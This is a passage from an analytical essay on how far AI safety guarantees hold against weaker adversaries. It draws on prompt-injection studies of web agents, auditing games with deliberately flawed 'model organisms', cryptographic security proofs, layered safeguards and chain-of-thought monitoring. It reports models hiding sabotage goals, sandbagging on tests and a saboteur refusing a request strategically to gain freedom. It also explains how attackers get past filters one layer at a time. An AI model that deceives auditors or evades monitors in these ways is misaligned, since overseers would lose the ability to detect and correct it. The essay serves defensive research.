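Most of these defences failed before anyone adapted the attack. In most cases, the original pop-ups succeeded at least 87% of the time. The clearest exception was SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots. For one type of agent, it held the original pop-ups to a 15.9% success rate, but adapting the attack raised this to 80.6%. Several of the defences had stopped nearly all the attacks in an older benchmark, whose pop-ups stated their harmful purpose openly. A more realistic fixed set of pop-ups was therefore enough to expose most of the weaknesses.

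An attacker may not need access to the target. Pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues refined against one agent succeeded 84–95% of the time, on average, against agents running on two other models. But all three models were fairly small, and the best models of 2026 might resist better.

### Training against the attackers

If a defence fails because its designers trained it on old attacks, they could use adversarial training and keep adding new attacks to the training data. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in 2022 with its filter for text about injuries. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes the work, which aimed to avoid even a single failure while the filter was in use.

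Redwood trained the system against three kinds of attack: people wrote examples by hand, software paraphrased earlier successful attacks, and people rewrote text with the help of a software tool. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, attackers could still exploit the system after this training.

That essay divides defences into those that someone has broken and those that nobody has seriously tried to break. It also says greater ability is unlikely to solve the problem. The same team trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent won 97% of their games, though training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

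He and colleagues propose a newer version of Redwood's approach. They reward an attacking program for finding varied attacks, then train the defended model on those attacks and teach it to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% for one model and 3.8% for the other. This is much better than the older defences, but He and colleagues chose the attacks themselves. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that most improvised defences of the past decade also seemed effective until later tests exposed their flaws.

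Training a defence on attacks can also make it flag too many harmless inputs. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on their pop-ups, the success rate of the original attacks fell to 0%. But the detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, so a user would soon switch it off. Nobody had adapted the pop-ups to the new detector, so the 0% applies only to the original attacks.

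### Would a real attacker go to this trouble?

Some researchers think we learn little about real danger from such tests. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on fooling image classifiers mostly studied "abstract, toy games". The attacker was typically given an image and could change it only very slightly, often too little for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to obey that rule. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match, for example, has to get past a copyright detector but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because the viewers won't mind.

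Their objection is therefore partly that researchers had made the attacker too weak. They wanted each paper to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, give at least one realistic example, and specify who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. A fixed attack set always gives the defender this advantage, but a real attacker can usually study a defence after its release.

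Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that researchers had assumed too sophisticated an attacker. Computing gradients here means using a model's internals to calculate which small change to an input will do the most damage. There was plenty of evidence that actual attackers used simple tactics, so security teams had not prioritised defences against gradient-based attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade systems that detect network intrusions.

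This objection is weaker for language models. Nasr and colleagues needed gradients for only one of the 12 defences, and the people in their competition only typed text into a web page. Many criminals could do the same, though it is uncertain how many will try.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for prompt injections and confirmed about 15,400 on 11,700 pages. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of them. Many of the injections came from website owners who wanted to detect AI bots or stop them from using the site's content. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when they were given the page's structure as well as its text.

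Google found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote a business. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but attackers weren't making significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, the number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

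Both studies support Apruzzese and colleagues' view of the typical attacker. But both started with a search for known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would tend to miss the attacks that look most harmless. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected read like routine office notices. Neither study covered private email, where an attacker targeting a particular victim might prefer to act.

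Attackers also have little reason to use anything better while simple tactics work. If a filter stops those tactics, attackers' past behaviour becomes a poor guide to what they will do next. Fixed tests can help a developer estimate how many of today's common attacks a defence will stop. But a developer whose agent can move money or delete files also needs to know what happens when someone tries harder, and only an adaptive test can show that. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited protection against unsophisticated attackers.

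The small changes in image research at least made it easy to tell when an attack had succeeded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have made adversarial problems less clearly defined. In the StruQ test, for example, Nasr and colleagues' attacking program got a high score by repeating a phrase many times until the model echoed it, which showed little about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues had to check every successful attack by hand.

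### When the model is the adversary

Developers can pay people to imitate criminals, but to test a technique on a misaligned model, researchers have to train one. They call a model deliberately trained to have a flaw a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Since the first team knows what the flaw is, it can measure how well the auditors do.

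Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025 in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which had learned to exploit the biases of the reward models that developers use to predict human ratings. It had learned to conceal this objective, but three of the four teams found it.

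One model and four teams are too few to establish how reliable auditing is, and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

The largest successor is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 hidden behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools,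 and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool, which used another model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The continuations sometimes revealed what the suspect model had learned. Tools that examine a model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall. Some made the agent less successful because it followed false leads they produced.

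The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Most of the tools made the agent slightly less successful with these hardest models. The figures may overstate the agent's ability, since every model had a flaw and wrong guesses carried no penalty.

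A smaller game included innocent models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. A researcher who normally audits Anthropic's models had two hours to judge all five, using about 2,100 test conversations from an automated auditor. He got all five right, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. The automated auditor's summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of conversations.

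These saboteurs had no training in evading an audit. In one conversation, an employee demanded that a saboteur release an AI model without permission. It refused, which looked like good behaviour, but in its written reasoning it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and noted that refusing might get it more freedom later. If it hadn't written this down, the conversation would have counted in its favour.

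Auditors do worse when the evidence is less obvious. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. Even in a trial round with simple models, they missed one of the two sandbagging models. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports similar difficulty in a game about sabotaged research projects.

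### Are planted flaws easier to catch?

A success rate on planted flaws is useful to a developer only if accidental flaws are about as hard to find, and there are reasons to expect them to be harder. Researchers usually plant a flaw with a short burst of training on one subject, which leaves unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models trained this way with that of the original models. The differences revealed the subject of the training, even when the models processed unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once and would probably leave much weaker traces. The auditor in AuditBench also had the advantage of knowing that there was something to find.

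On the other hand, researchers often train these models to hide their flaws, and a model with an accidental flaw may not have been trained that way. Anthropic's agents also noticed behaviour in Claude Opus 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. So some accidental flaws are easy to find, but nobody knows how many the agents missed.

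The answer may also vary between models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites research in which tools that examine a model's internals gave results that depended strongly and unpredictably on how the researchers had trained the model. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditors on many types of model because nobody knows which type most resembles a future misaligned one.

An equivalent of the adaptive attacker would be a model that had learned to defeat the auditors' tools. AuditBench partly meets this standard, since its models learned to resist prompts that had made them confess. Treutlein and colleagues suggest training saboteurs that hide their goals or recognise when they are being tested.

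Until such tests exist, a developer can't tell how much a clean audit should lower their estimate of the chance that a model is flawed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, and the auditors never report a flaw in a model that has none. A clean report lowers that chance to about 5% if the auditors find 51% of flaws, as with AuditBench's easiest models, but only to 8% if they find 22%, as with the hardest.

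## Judging a guarantee that holds only against weaker adversaries

A clean audit protects a developer mainly against models that are bad at hiding their flaws. Much of the evidence about alignment techniques similarly supports a partial guarantee, which holds only against adversaries weaker than the strongest one that might appear.

| What the guarantee limits | Example from cryptography | Example from AI |
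|---|---|---|
| The adversary's capability | An eavesdropper who can't factor large numbers | A model that can't plan sabotage without writing the plan down |
| Its knowledge or access | A thief who copies a disk once and leaves | A user who can send prompts but can't retrain the model |
| The kinds of attack | A participant who snoops but follows the instructions | An attacker who uses only published jailbreaks |
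| How hard training has pushed against the technique | No close equivalent | A deception detector that has played no part in training |

The last limit has no close equivalent in cryptography, because using a cipher doesn't change the people who attack it. Training a model against a detector, however, can produce a model that evades it.

### What a weaker guarantee is good for

Proofs that rule out some attacks let testers concentrate on the rest. Suppose testers have 1,000 hours to divide equally among ten kinds of attack. If a proof rules out six, they can spend 250 hours on each of the other four, instead of 100. Koblitz and Menezes credit Brian Snow, a former US National Security Agency official, with pointing out the drawback that attackers can read the proof too and will stop wasting effort on attacks that can't work. Defenders therefore need to do the extra testing of the remaining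 attacks.

Even a loose proof can rule out a serious mistake. Damgård gives the example of PKCS#1, a standard for RSA encryption. In an older version, the receiver's error messages revealed something about the decrypted text, and Daniel Bleichenbacher used those messages to break the encryption without solving the RSA problem. A reduction to that problem would have ruled out his attack.

### Making honest behaviour compulsory

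Cryptographers can sometimes convert a weak guarantee into a strong one. *How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) did this for joint calculations on private data. The paper began with semi-honest participants, such as a voter who respects the majority's decision but wants to know how everyone voted.

One of their building blocks shows why this guarantee is weak. In it, Alice has two secret bits. Bob may read one of them, and Alice must not learn which one he chose.

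1. Alice publishes a function f that anyone can compute but only she can reverse.
2. Bob wants the first bit. He picks two random values, x and y, and sends Alice f(x) and y.
3. Alice reverses f on both values. She derives an unpredictable bit from each result and uses these two bits to mask her secrets.
4. Bob knows x, so he can unmask the first secret. He can't reverse f on y, so the second stays hidden.

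Both values Alice receives look random, so she can't tell which secret Bob will read. But Bob can cheat by sending f(x) and f(y), which lets him read both secrets.

Goldreich and colleagues prevented such cheating with a general method, which cryptographers call a compiler. Each participant first commits to an encoded version of their private data and receives encrypted random numbers to use. They must then prove that each message they send is exactly what the instructions require, given their data, random numbers and the messages so far. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing else. If Bob sends f(y) where the instructions call for y, he can't produce the proof. If he refuses to continue, the others reconstruct his data and finish without him.

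A malicious participant can therefore do no more than a semi-honest one. However, the compiled method needs more than half of the participants to be honest, while the original tolerates any number of semi-honest participants. Canetti and Lim (2004), in *Selected Topics in Cryptography*, present a general two-stage approach of making a protocol secure against semi-honest adversaries and then compiling it.

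AI developers can't apply the same method directly to a misaligned model. The compiler forces participants to run an agreed program, and a company could similarly prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights. But a misaligned model is already running its program correctly. The fault is in the program itself, and no one has written down the correct one to compare it with.

### Strengthening encryption

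The Fujisaki-Okamoto transform does something similar for public-key encryption. It starts with a scheme that protects messages from people who see only encrypted text. Such a scheme may fail against an attacker who can also submit altered messages and learn how the receiver decrypts them, as Rabin's scheme did with plain decryption.

Hofheinz, Hövelmanns and Kiltz, in *A Modular Analysis of the Fujisaki-Okamoto Transformation*, break the transform into parts. In one version, two people use it to agree on a secret key:

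1. The sender picks a random message and hashes it to get the "random" numbers that the encryption needs.
2. The sender encrypts the message with those numbers, and hashes the message together with the encrypted text to get the key.
3. The receiver decrypts the text, repeats the sender's encryption and compares the result with what arrived.
4. If the two match, the receiver calculates the same key. If they don't, the receiver calculates a useless key from the encrypted text and a private random value.

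An attacker who alters the encrypted text will almost always fail the comparison and learn nothing useful. To pass it, the attacker would normally have to properly encrypt a message they already know, and so would learn nothing new from the receiver's answer.

The US government's new standard for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, uses this transform. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism*, which defines the standard, also specifies the weaker scheme inside it, K-PKE, but forbids developers to use that scheme on its own. K-PKE's weaker guarantee is still valuable because ML-KEM is built on it.

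The proof that the conversion works treats the hash functions as random oracles. If the original scheme meets only the weakest usual definition of security, the proven guarantee is also weaker by a factor equal to the number of hashes the attacker computes. A somewhat stronger starting scheme avoids almost all of this loss, but all the proofs by Hofheinz and colleagues against attackers with quantum computers are loose.

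The original transform also required decryption to always work, but in many lattice schemes it occasionally fails. Attackers might exploit such failures, so Hofheinz and colleagues included them in their analysis. For the smallest version of ML-KEM, the failure rate is 2⁻¹³⁸·⁸, or about one in 6 × 10⁴¹.

Earlier versions of their paper contained two incorrect theorems about parts of the transform. Daniel Bernstein and Edoardo Persichetti noticed that these theorems needed an extra condition, which the complete transform meets. *(Un)breakable Curses* (Hövelmanns, Hülsing and colleagues, 2025) reports that the receiver's comparison is slow and has introduced side-channel vulnerabilities. Attackers exploit these by measuring things such as a device's timing or power use, so a step that protects against one kind of attacker can help another.

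### The snapshot attacker

A partial guarantee is worth little if no real adversary stays within its limit. Designers of encrypted databases relied on such a guarantee. Suppose a shop wants a cloud company to store and search its customer records without being able to read them. Ordinary encryption hides the information the server needs for a search, so designers use schemes that reveal a little, such as which of two encrypted values comes first in the alphabet.

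That can be enough to reveal nearly all the data, because an attacker with a similar list of names can match the common ones and use alphabetical order to narrow down the others. In a case study of customer records, Grubbs and Sekniqi (2016) described attacks that recovered 99% of first names, 97% of last names and 90% of birthdates from the most widely used scheme of this type.

Attackers learn more when they can watch many searches. After researchers disproved the original security claims for two systems, CryptDB and Mylar, the designers made a weaker claim, that the data would be safe from a "snapshot attacker", who copies the system once and never sees a search. This sounds like a realistic description of a thief who breaks in, copies the data and leaves.

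Grubbs, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Why Your Encrypted Database Is Not Secure*, pointed out that a real snapshot contains information about past searches. The Morning Paper's *Why your encrypted database is not secure* (2017) explains where a thief would find it:

- **On the disk:** the database keeps logs so that it can recover from a crash. A thief can use them to reconstruct every recent command that changed the data.
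- **In diagnostic tables:** the database records current and past commands to help engineers find out why it is slow. An attacker can read these tables by typing commands into a badly written web form.
- **In memory:** the database keeps recent commands and results so that it can answer faster.

To test how long commands stay in memory, the researchers sent MySQL, a common database program, a search containing a random string. They followed it with 1,000 other searches and 500 insertions, waited 20 minutes, and sent 100,000 more searches. The full text of the original search was still in three places in memory, and the random string was in three more.

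A search of an encrypted database contains a token that tells the server which records match. In many of these databases, a thief who finds one token can start working out what the search was for and what the matching records say. Grubbs and colleagues concluded that an attacker who steals a snapshot of the system but can't see past searches does not exist. A new database that erased all traces of past searches might hide them from a snapshot attacker, but they considered it an open question whether anyone could build a practical one.

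The designers had limited how long the thief was present and assumed that this also limited what the thief could learn. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a model doesn't know how its monitor works because nobody has told it. If the model writes code for the developer, it may come across the monitor's instructions in the developer's files.

Koblitz and Menezes describe a subtler example involving passwords. Shai Halevi and Hugo Krawczyk proved that a login procedure was secure even if its encryption met only a weak condition. In their model, the attacker could contact the server only by pretending to be a user, Alice. Maurizio Boyarsky found an encryption scheme that met the weak condition but let an attacker who watched Alice log in learn her password by opening a second account. Stronger encryption would have prevented this attack, although the proof didn't seem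 to require it. When strengthening a component takes little extra computation, as is often true of the Fujisaki-Okamoto transform, a designer doesn't have to guess exactly how weak the attacker is.

### Combining two defences

Developers can also respond to a weak guarantee by adding another. Cryptographers call a construction a robust combiner if it stays secure when one of its parts fails. *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005) defines the general case, a (k, n) combiner, which takes n candidate schemes and is secure if at least k of them are.

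Joining the outputs of two hash functions is a simple (1, 2) combiner against collisions, which are pairs of messages with the same hash. Two messages collide under the joined function only if they collide under both hash functions, so nobody can find a collision in the joined function as long as at least one of the two is collision-resistant.

It is tempting to go further and assume that two good functions are much better than one. By trying random messages, an attacker can find a collision in a 160-bit hash function after about 2⁸⁰ attempts. The joined output has 320 bits, so one might expect a collision to take 2¹⁶⁰. In 2004, Joux, in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*, showed that it takes far less work if one of the functions processes a message block by block:

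1. Find two possible first blocks that lead to the same intermediate result. This takes about 2⁸⁰ steps.
2. Starting from that result, find two second blocks that again lead to the same result. There are now four messages with the same hash, because either first block works with either second block.
3. Continue for 80 blocks. This gives 2⁸⁰ messages with the same hash, for about 80 × 2⁸⁰ ≈ 2⁸⁶ steps.
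4. Hash these messages with the second function. Among so many, two will probably collide there too.

The attack works even if the second function is unrelated to the first or perfectly random. Adding a third function of the same size increases the work required to only about 2⁹⁵ steps, rather than 2²⁴⁰. Joux's result refutes the belief that the functions' strengths multiply, but it is consistent with the combiner's guarantee that the whole is at least as strong as its strongest part.

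A combiner for one goal may also fail at another. Suppose a website stores two joined hashes of each user's four-digit code. A thief who can reverse either hash function can recover the code and use the other hash to confirm it, so the combination is as weak as its weaker part. Herzberg (2002), in *Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners*, similarly found that encrypting a message twice with different schemes is a robust combiner under some definitions of security but not others.

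For some tasks, combining versions is itself difficult. Harnik and colleagues studied the procedure that lets Bob read one of Alice's two secrets. They proved that a natural class of methods can't combine two versions of it so that one good version is enough. They also found an efficient method for combining three versions when at least two are good.

A defence against one attack can enable another. Koblitz and Menezes describe devices that perform dummy calculations so that an attacker can't learn a key from the device's timing or power use. But an error in a dummy step doesn't change the output, so an attacker who can cause faults in the device may be able to identify the dummy steps and thereby learn part of the key.

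### Layers of AI safeguards

Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that no single insight will make AI safe and that developers will need several layers of defence with different weaknesses. How much the layers help depends on how often those weaknesses overlap.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, filters its answers and monitors its actions, and each layer misses 10% of harmful cases. If the misses are independent, all three layers miss 0.1³, or 0.1% of cases. But suppose half of each layer's misses have the same cause, such as a rare language that none of them handles well. Those requests make up 5% of all cases and get past every layer. In the remaining 95%, each layer misses about one case in 19, so if those misses are independent, all three miss about 0.01% of the total. About 5% of cases then get through, 50 times as many as when all misses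 are independent.

| Share of each layer's misses with a common cause | Missed by three layers | Missed by four layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Once a common cause accounts for even a tenth of the misses, adding a fourth layer with the same weakness hardly helps. Replacing one of the three with a layer that handles the rare language as well as it handles other languages would help more, cutting the 5% to about 0.5%.

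A developer can estimate how much the layers' misses overlap by running all three on the same 1,000 harmful cases. If each layer misses 10% of them and the misses are independent, about one case should get past all three. If half of each layer's misses have a cause common to all three, about 50 should. Testing each layer separately can't distinguish these possibilities, because each layer's miss rate is 10% in both.

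False alarms also accumulate across layers. If each of the three layers independently blocks 5% of harmless requests, together they block about 14%. Blocking a request when any layer flags it is therefore a robust combiner for catching harm, but not for letting harmless requests through.

An attacker may be able to defeat the layers one at a time, as Joux did with hash functions. Suppose each of two filters independently lets through one in 1,000 random rewordings of a request. An attacker who has to get past both at once needs about a million attempts. But an attacker who finds a phrase that reliably gets past the first filter, and can vary the rest of the request without losing that effect, needs only about 1,000 attempts for each filter. Developers can make this harder by not revealing which layer rejected a request. The attack on TLS's padding depended on learning which check had failed.

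Some evidence suggests that AI safeguards share weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues found that malicious pop-ups refined against one web agent usually also worked against agents running on other models. If a developer has one model check another, the same trick may therefore deceive both. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters gives another reason for shared weaknesses, since a request that takes too much computation for one fast filter may also take too much for the next. Their small experiments with two real filters are consistent with this.

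This evidence is indirect. It is a good reason not to assume by default that layers fail independently, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often a particular set of layers will miss the same case. A new, more capable model may also defeat several layers at once, so the combination may fail suddenly.

### When to rely on a partial guarantee

Whether a partial guarantee is good enough depends on what happens when an adversary exceeds its limit. Let p be the probability that this happens and c the probability that people notice in time. Let H be the harm if they don't notice, and h the harm that remains if they do. Relying on the guarantee is worthwhile, on average, if the benefit is greater than

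p × [(1 − c)H + c·h]

Suppose a company would gain $1 million by relying on a safeguard that has a 10% chance of facing an adversary too strong for it. A failure would cost $100 million if it went unnoticed, and $2 million if the company noticed and repaired it.

| Chance of noticing | Can the company repair the damage? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | $10 million |
| 95% | Yes | $0.69 million |
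| 95% | No | $10 million |

Only the second case justifies relying on the safeguard. The company reduces its losses from a failure only if it both notices the failure and can undo it. If the company can neither limit nor reverse the harm, p has to be very small. For a catastrophe, an average in dollars may also be the wrong measure, and people may reasonably demand a much stronger guarantee.

The formula suggests six conditions. The limit on the adversary must actually hold, because otherwise p is close to 1, as it was for the snapshot attacker. People must also be able to check the limit, or nobody will know what p is. Goldreich and colleagues' compiler does this by checking every message, but Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can check the limits assumed in theorems about leaking devices.

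The limit must also hold for as long as people will rely on it, plus the time they need to replace it, which is often long. Windows on Theory notes that researchers knew of weaknesses in the hash function MD5 in 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020. Limits on an AI model's capability may expire much sooner. If each new model has a 20% chance of exceeding a limit, there is about a 49% chance that at least one of the next three will.

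Failures must be visible, which increases c. Windows on Theory considers detection more important than prevention for truly dangerous uses of AI. Someone who wants a model to answer a forbidden question needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection on every attempt. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of raising an alarm, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of raising at least one. The model can't reasonably refuse some suspicious questions because most people who ask them have good reasons, but an investigator can still follow up on them. But the advantage disappears if the attacker finds a kind of request that never raises an alarm.

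People must also be able to reverse the damage, which reduces h. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

Finally, whoever offers the guarantee must state its limit openly, because other people may rely on it. Damgård accepts unproved methods when people understand the risk, but they can't understand it if a vendor advertises "provable security" without saying that the proof covers only a snapshot attacker. Grubbs and colleagues advised reviewers of papers on encrypted databases to be very sceptical of such claims.

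### Using today's models to help align stronger ones

Some researchers hope to build an AI that is good at AI research and have it solve alignment before anyone deploys more powerful systems. This plan needs only a partial guarantee, because the research AI just has to be safe enough to do research. Developers can then use whatever it discovers to align the stronger systems.

The limit may not hold for long enough. Windows on Theory supports using AI in safety research but expects no clear gap between the arrival of the first expert AI researcher and the wide use of powerful AI agents, because capabilities improve unevenly and many companies are developing them at once. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, people may already be using AI in many settings where it could do great harm. The essay recommends always devoting a fixed, large enough share of computing power to safety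 research, monitoring and other protections, instead of planning to do the safety work first.

The helper will also have outside adversaries. An AI researcher has to browse the web, use other people's data and install their software. Any of these could contain a prompt injection, so even a perfectly loyal helper could produce sabotaged work.

How far people can check the helper depends on what they ask it for.

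| What the helper produces | How people can check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on a safeguard | Run it | The helper keeps a better attack to itself |
| A formal proof | Use a proof checker and read the theorem | The theorem isn't quite what people need |
| Code for an experiment | Read it and test it | The code has a flaw that no test triggers |
| A judgement that a training method is safe | Compare it with other evidence | The judgement is wrong in a way nobody can recognise |

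People hardly need to trust the helper for the first two, much as a receiver using the Fujisaki-Okamoto transform doesn't need to trust the sender. For the last, they depend almost entirely on the limit being true. The theorems about debate between AI models are meant to make such judgements easier to check, but they assume conditions that nobody has shown to hold for real models. Developers can therefore rely on helpers to find weaknesses sooner than they can rely on them to declare that none remain.

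The risk also accumulates if each generation of models helps to align the next. If every handover has an independent 95% chance of success, ten in a row have about a 60% chance. Catching and repairing half of the failures would raise this to about 78%. Repairs are easiest while the new model is still in a restricted setting, where people can discard it and train another. They may be much harder once companies depend on the model or it has helped to train its own successor. Windows on Theory predicts that there will be no clear gap. If so, this plan has a problem even if the helpers are honest, because people would have less time to find mistakes while they can still correct them.

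### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or another model can read this text for signs of sabotage. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, such reasoning revealed a saboteur's hidden goal. According to Windows on Theory, researchers are unlikely to understand models' internal workings reliably enough to use them for monitoring, but reading the models' written reasoning may be significantly more robust.

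This technique works only against models that need to write down a harmful plan and that write it in a form the reader understands. Developers can partly check whether a model needs to write by giving it difficult sabotage tasks in a simulation, with and without room to reason in writing. Suppose it succeeds in 60% of the tasks when it can write and 2% when it can't. Then nearly all of its ability to carry out this sabotage depends on written reasoning. If its successor still succeeds in 60% with writing but manages 30% without it, only about half of that ability depends on written reasoning. A model might fail such a test on purpose, so testers would also need to train a copy to succeed without writing.

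Checking whether the text is honest is harder. Developers can plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether a monitor finds it in the reasoning, but a goal that a model picked up by accident might leave fewer traces there.

Developers can destroy the guarantee by training a model against the monitor, just as they can with a deception detector. They may be tempted to penalise the model when the monitor finds something bad in its reasoning. They should tell outsiders whether they have done so, because a clean transcript is much weaker evidence after such training.

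Models' need to write down their plans is already weakening. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Ordinary use may not reveal the change, because a model that can plan without writing its plans down produces the same clean transcripts as a model with no plans.

Developers therefore have to test for the loss. They can repeat the sabotage test on each new model and decide beforehand what result would make them stop relying on its reasoning. They also need another defence ready, such as limits on what the model may do without a person's approval. Until a test gives that result, reading the reasoning is most useful when the monitor finishes before the model acts, because people can still stop a harmful plan. Reading it a day later may only help explain how the damage happened.
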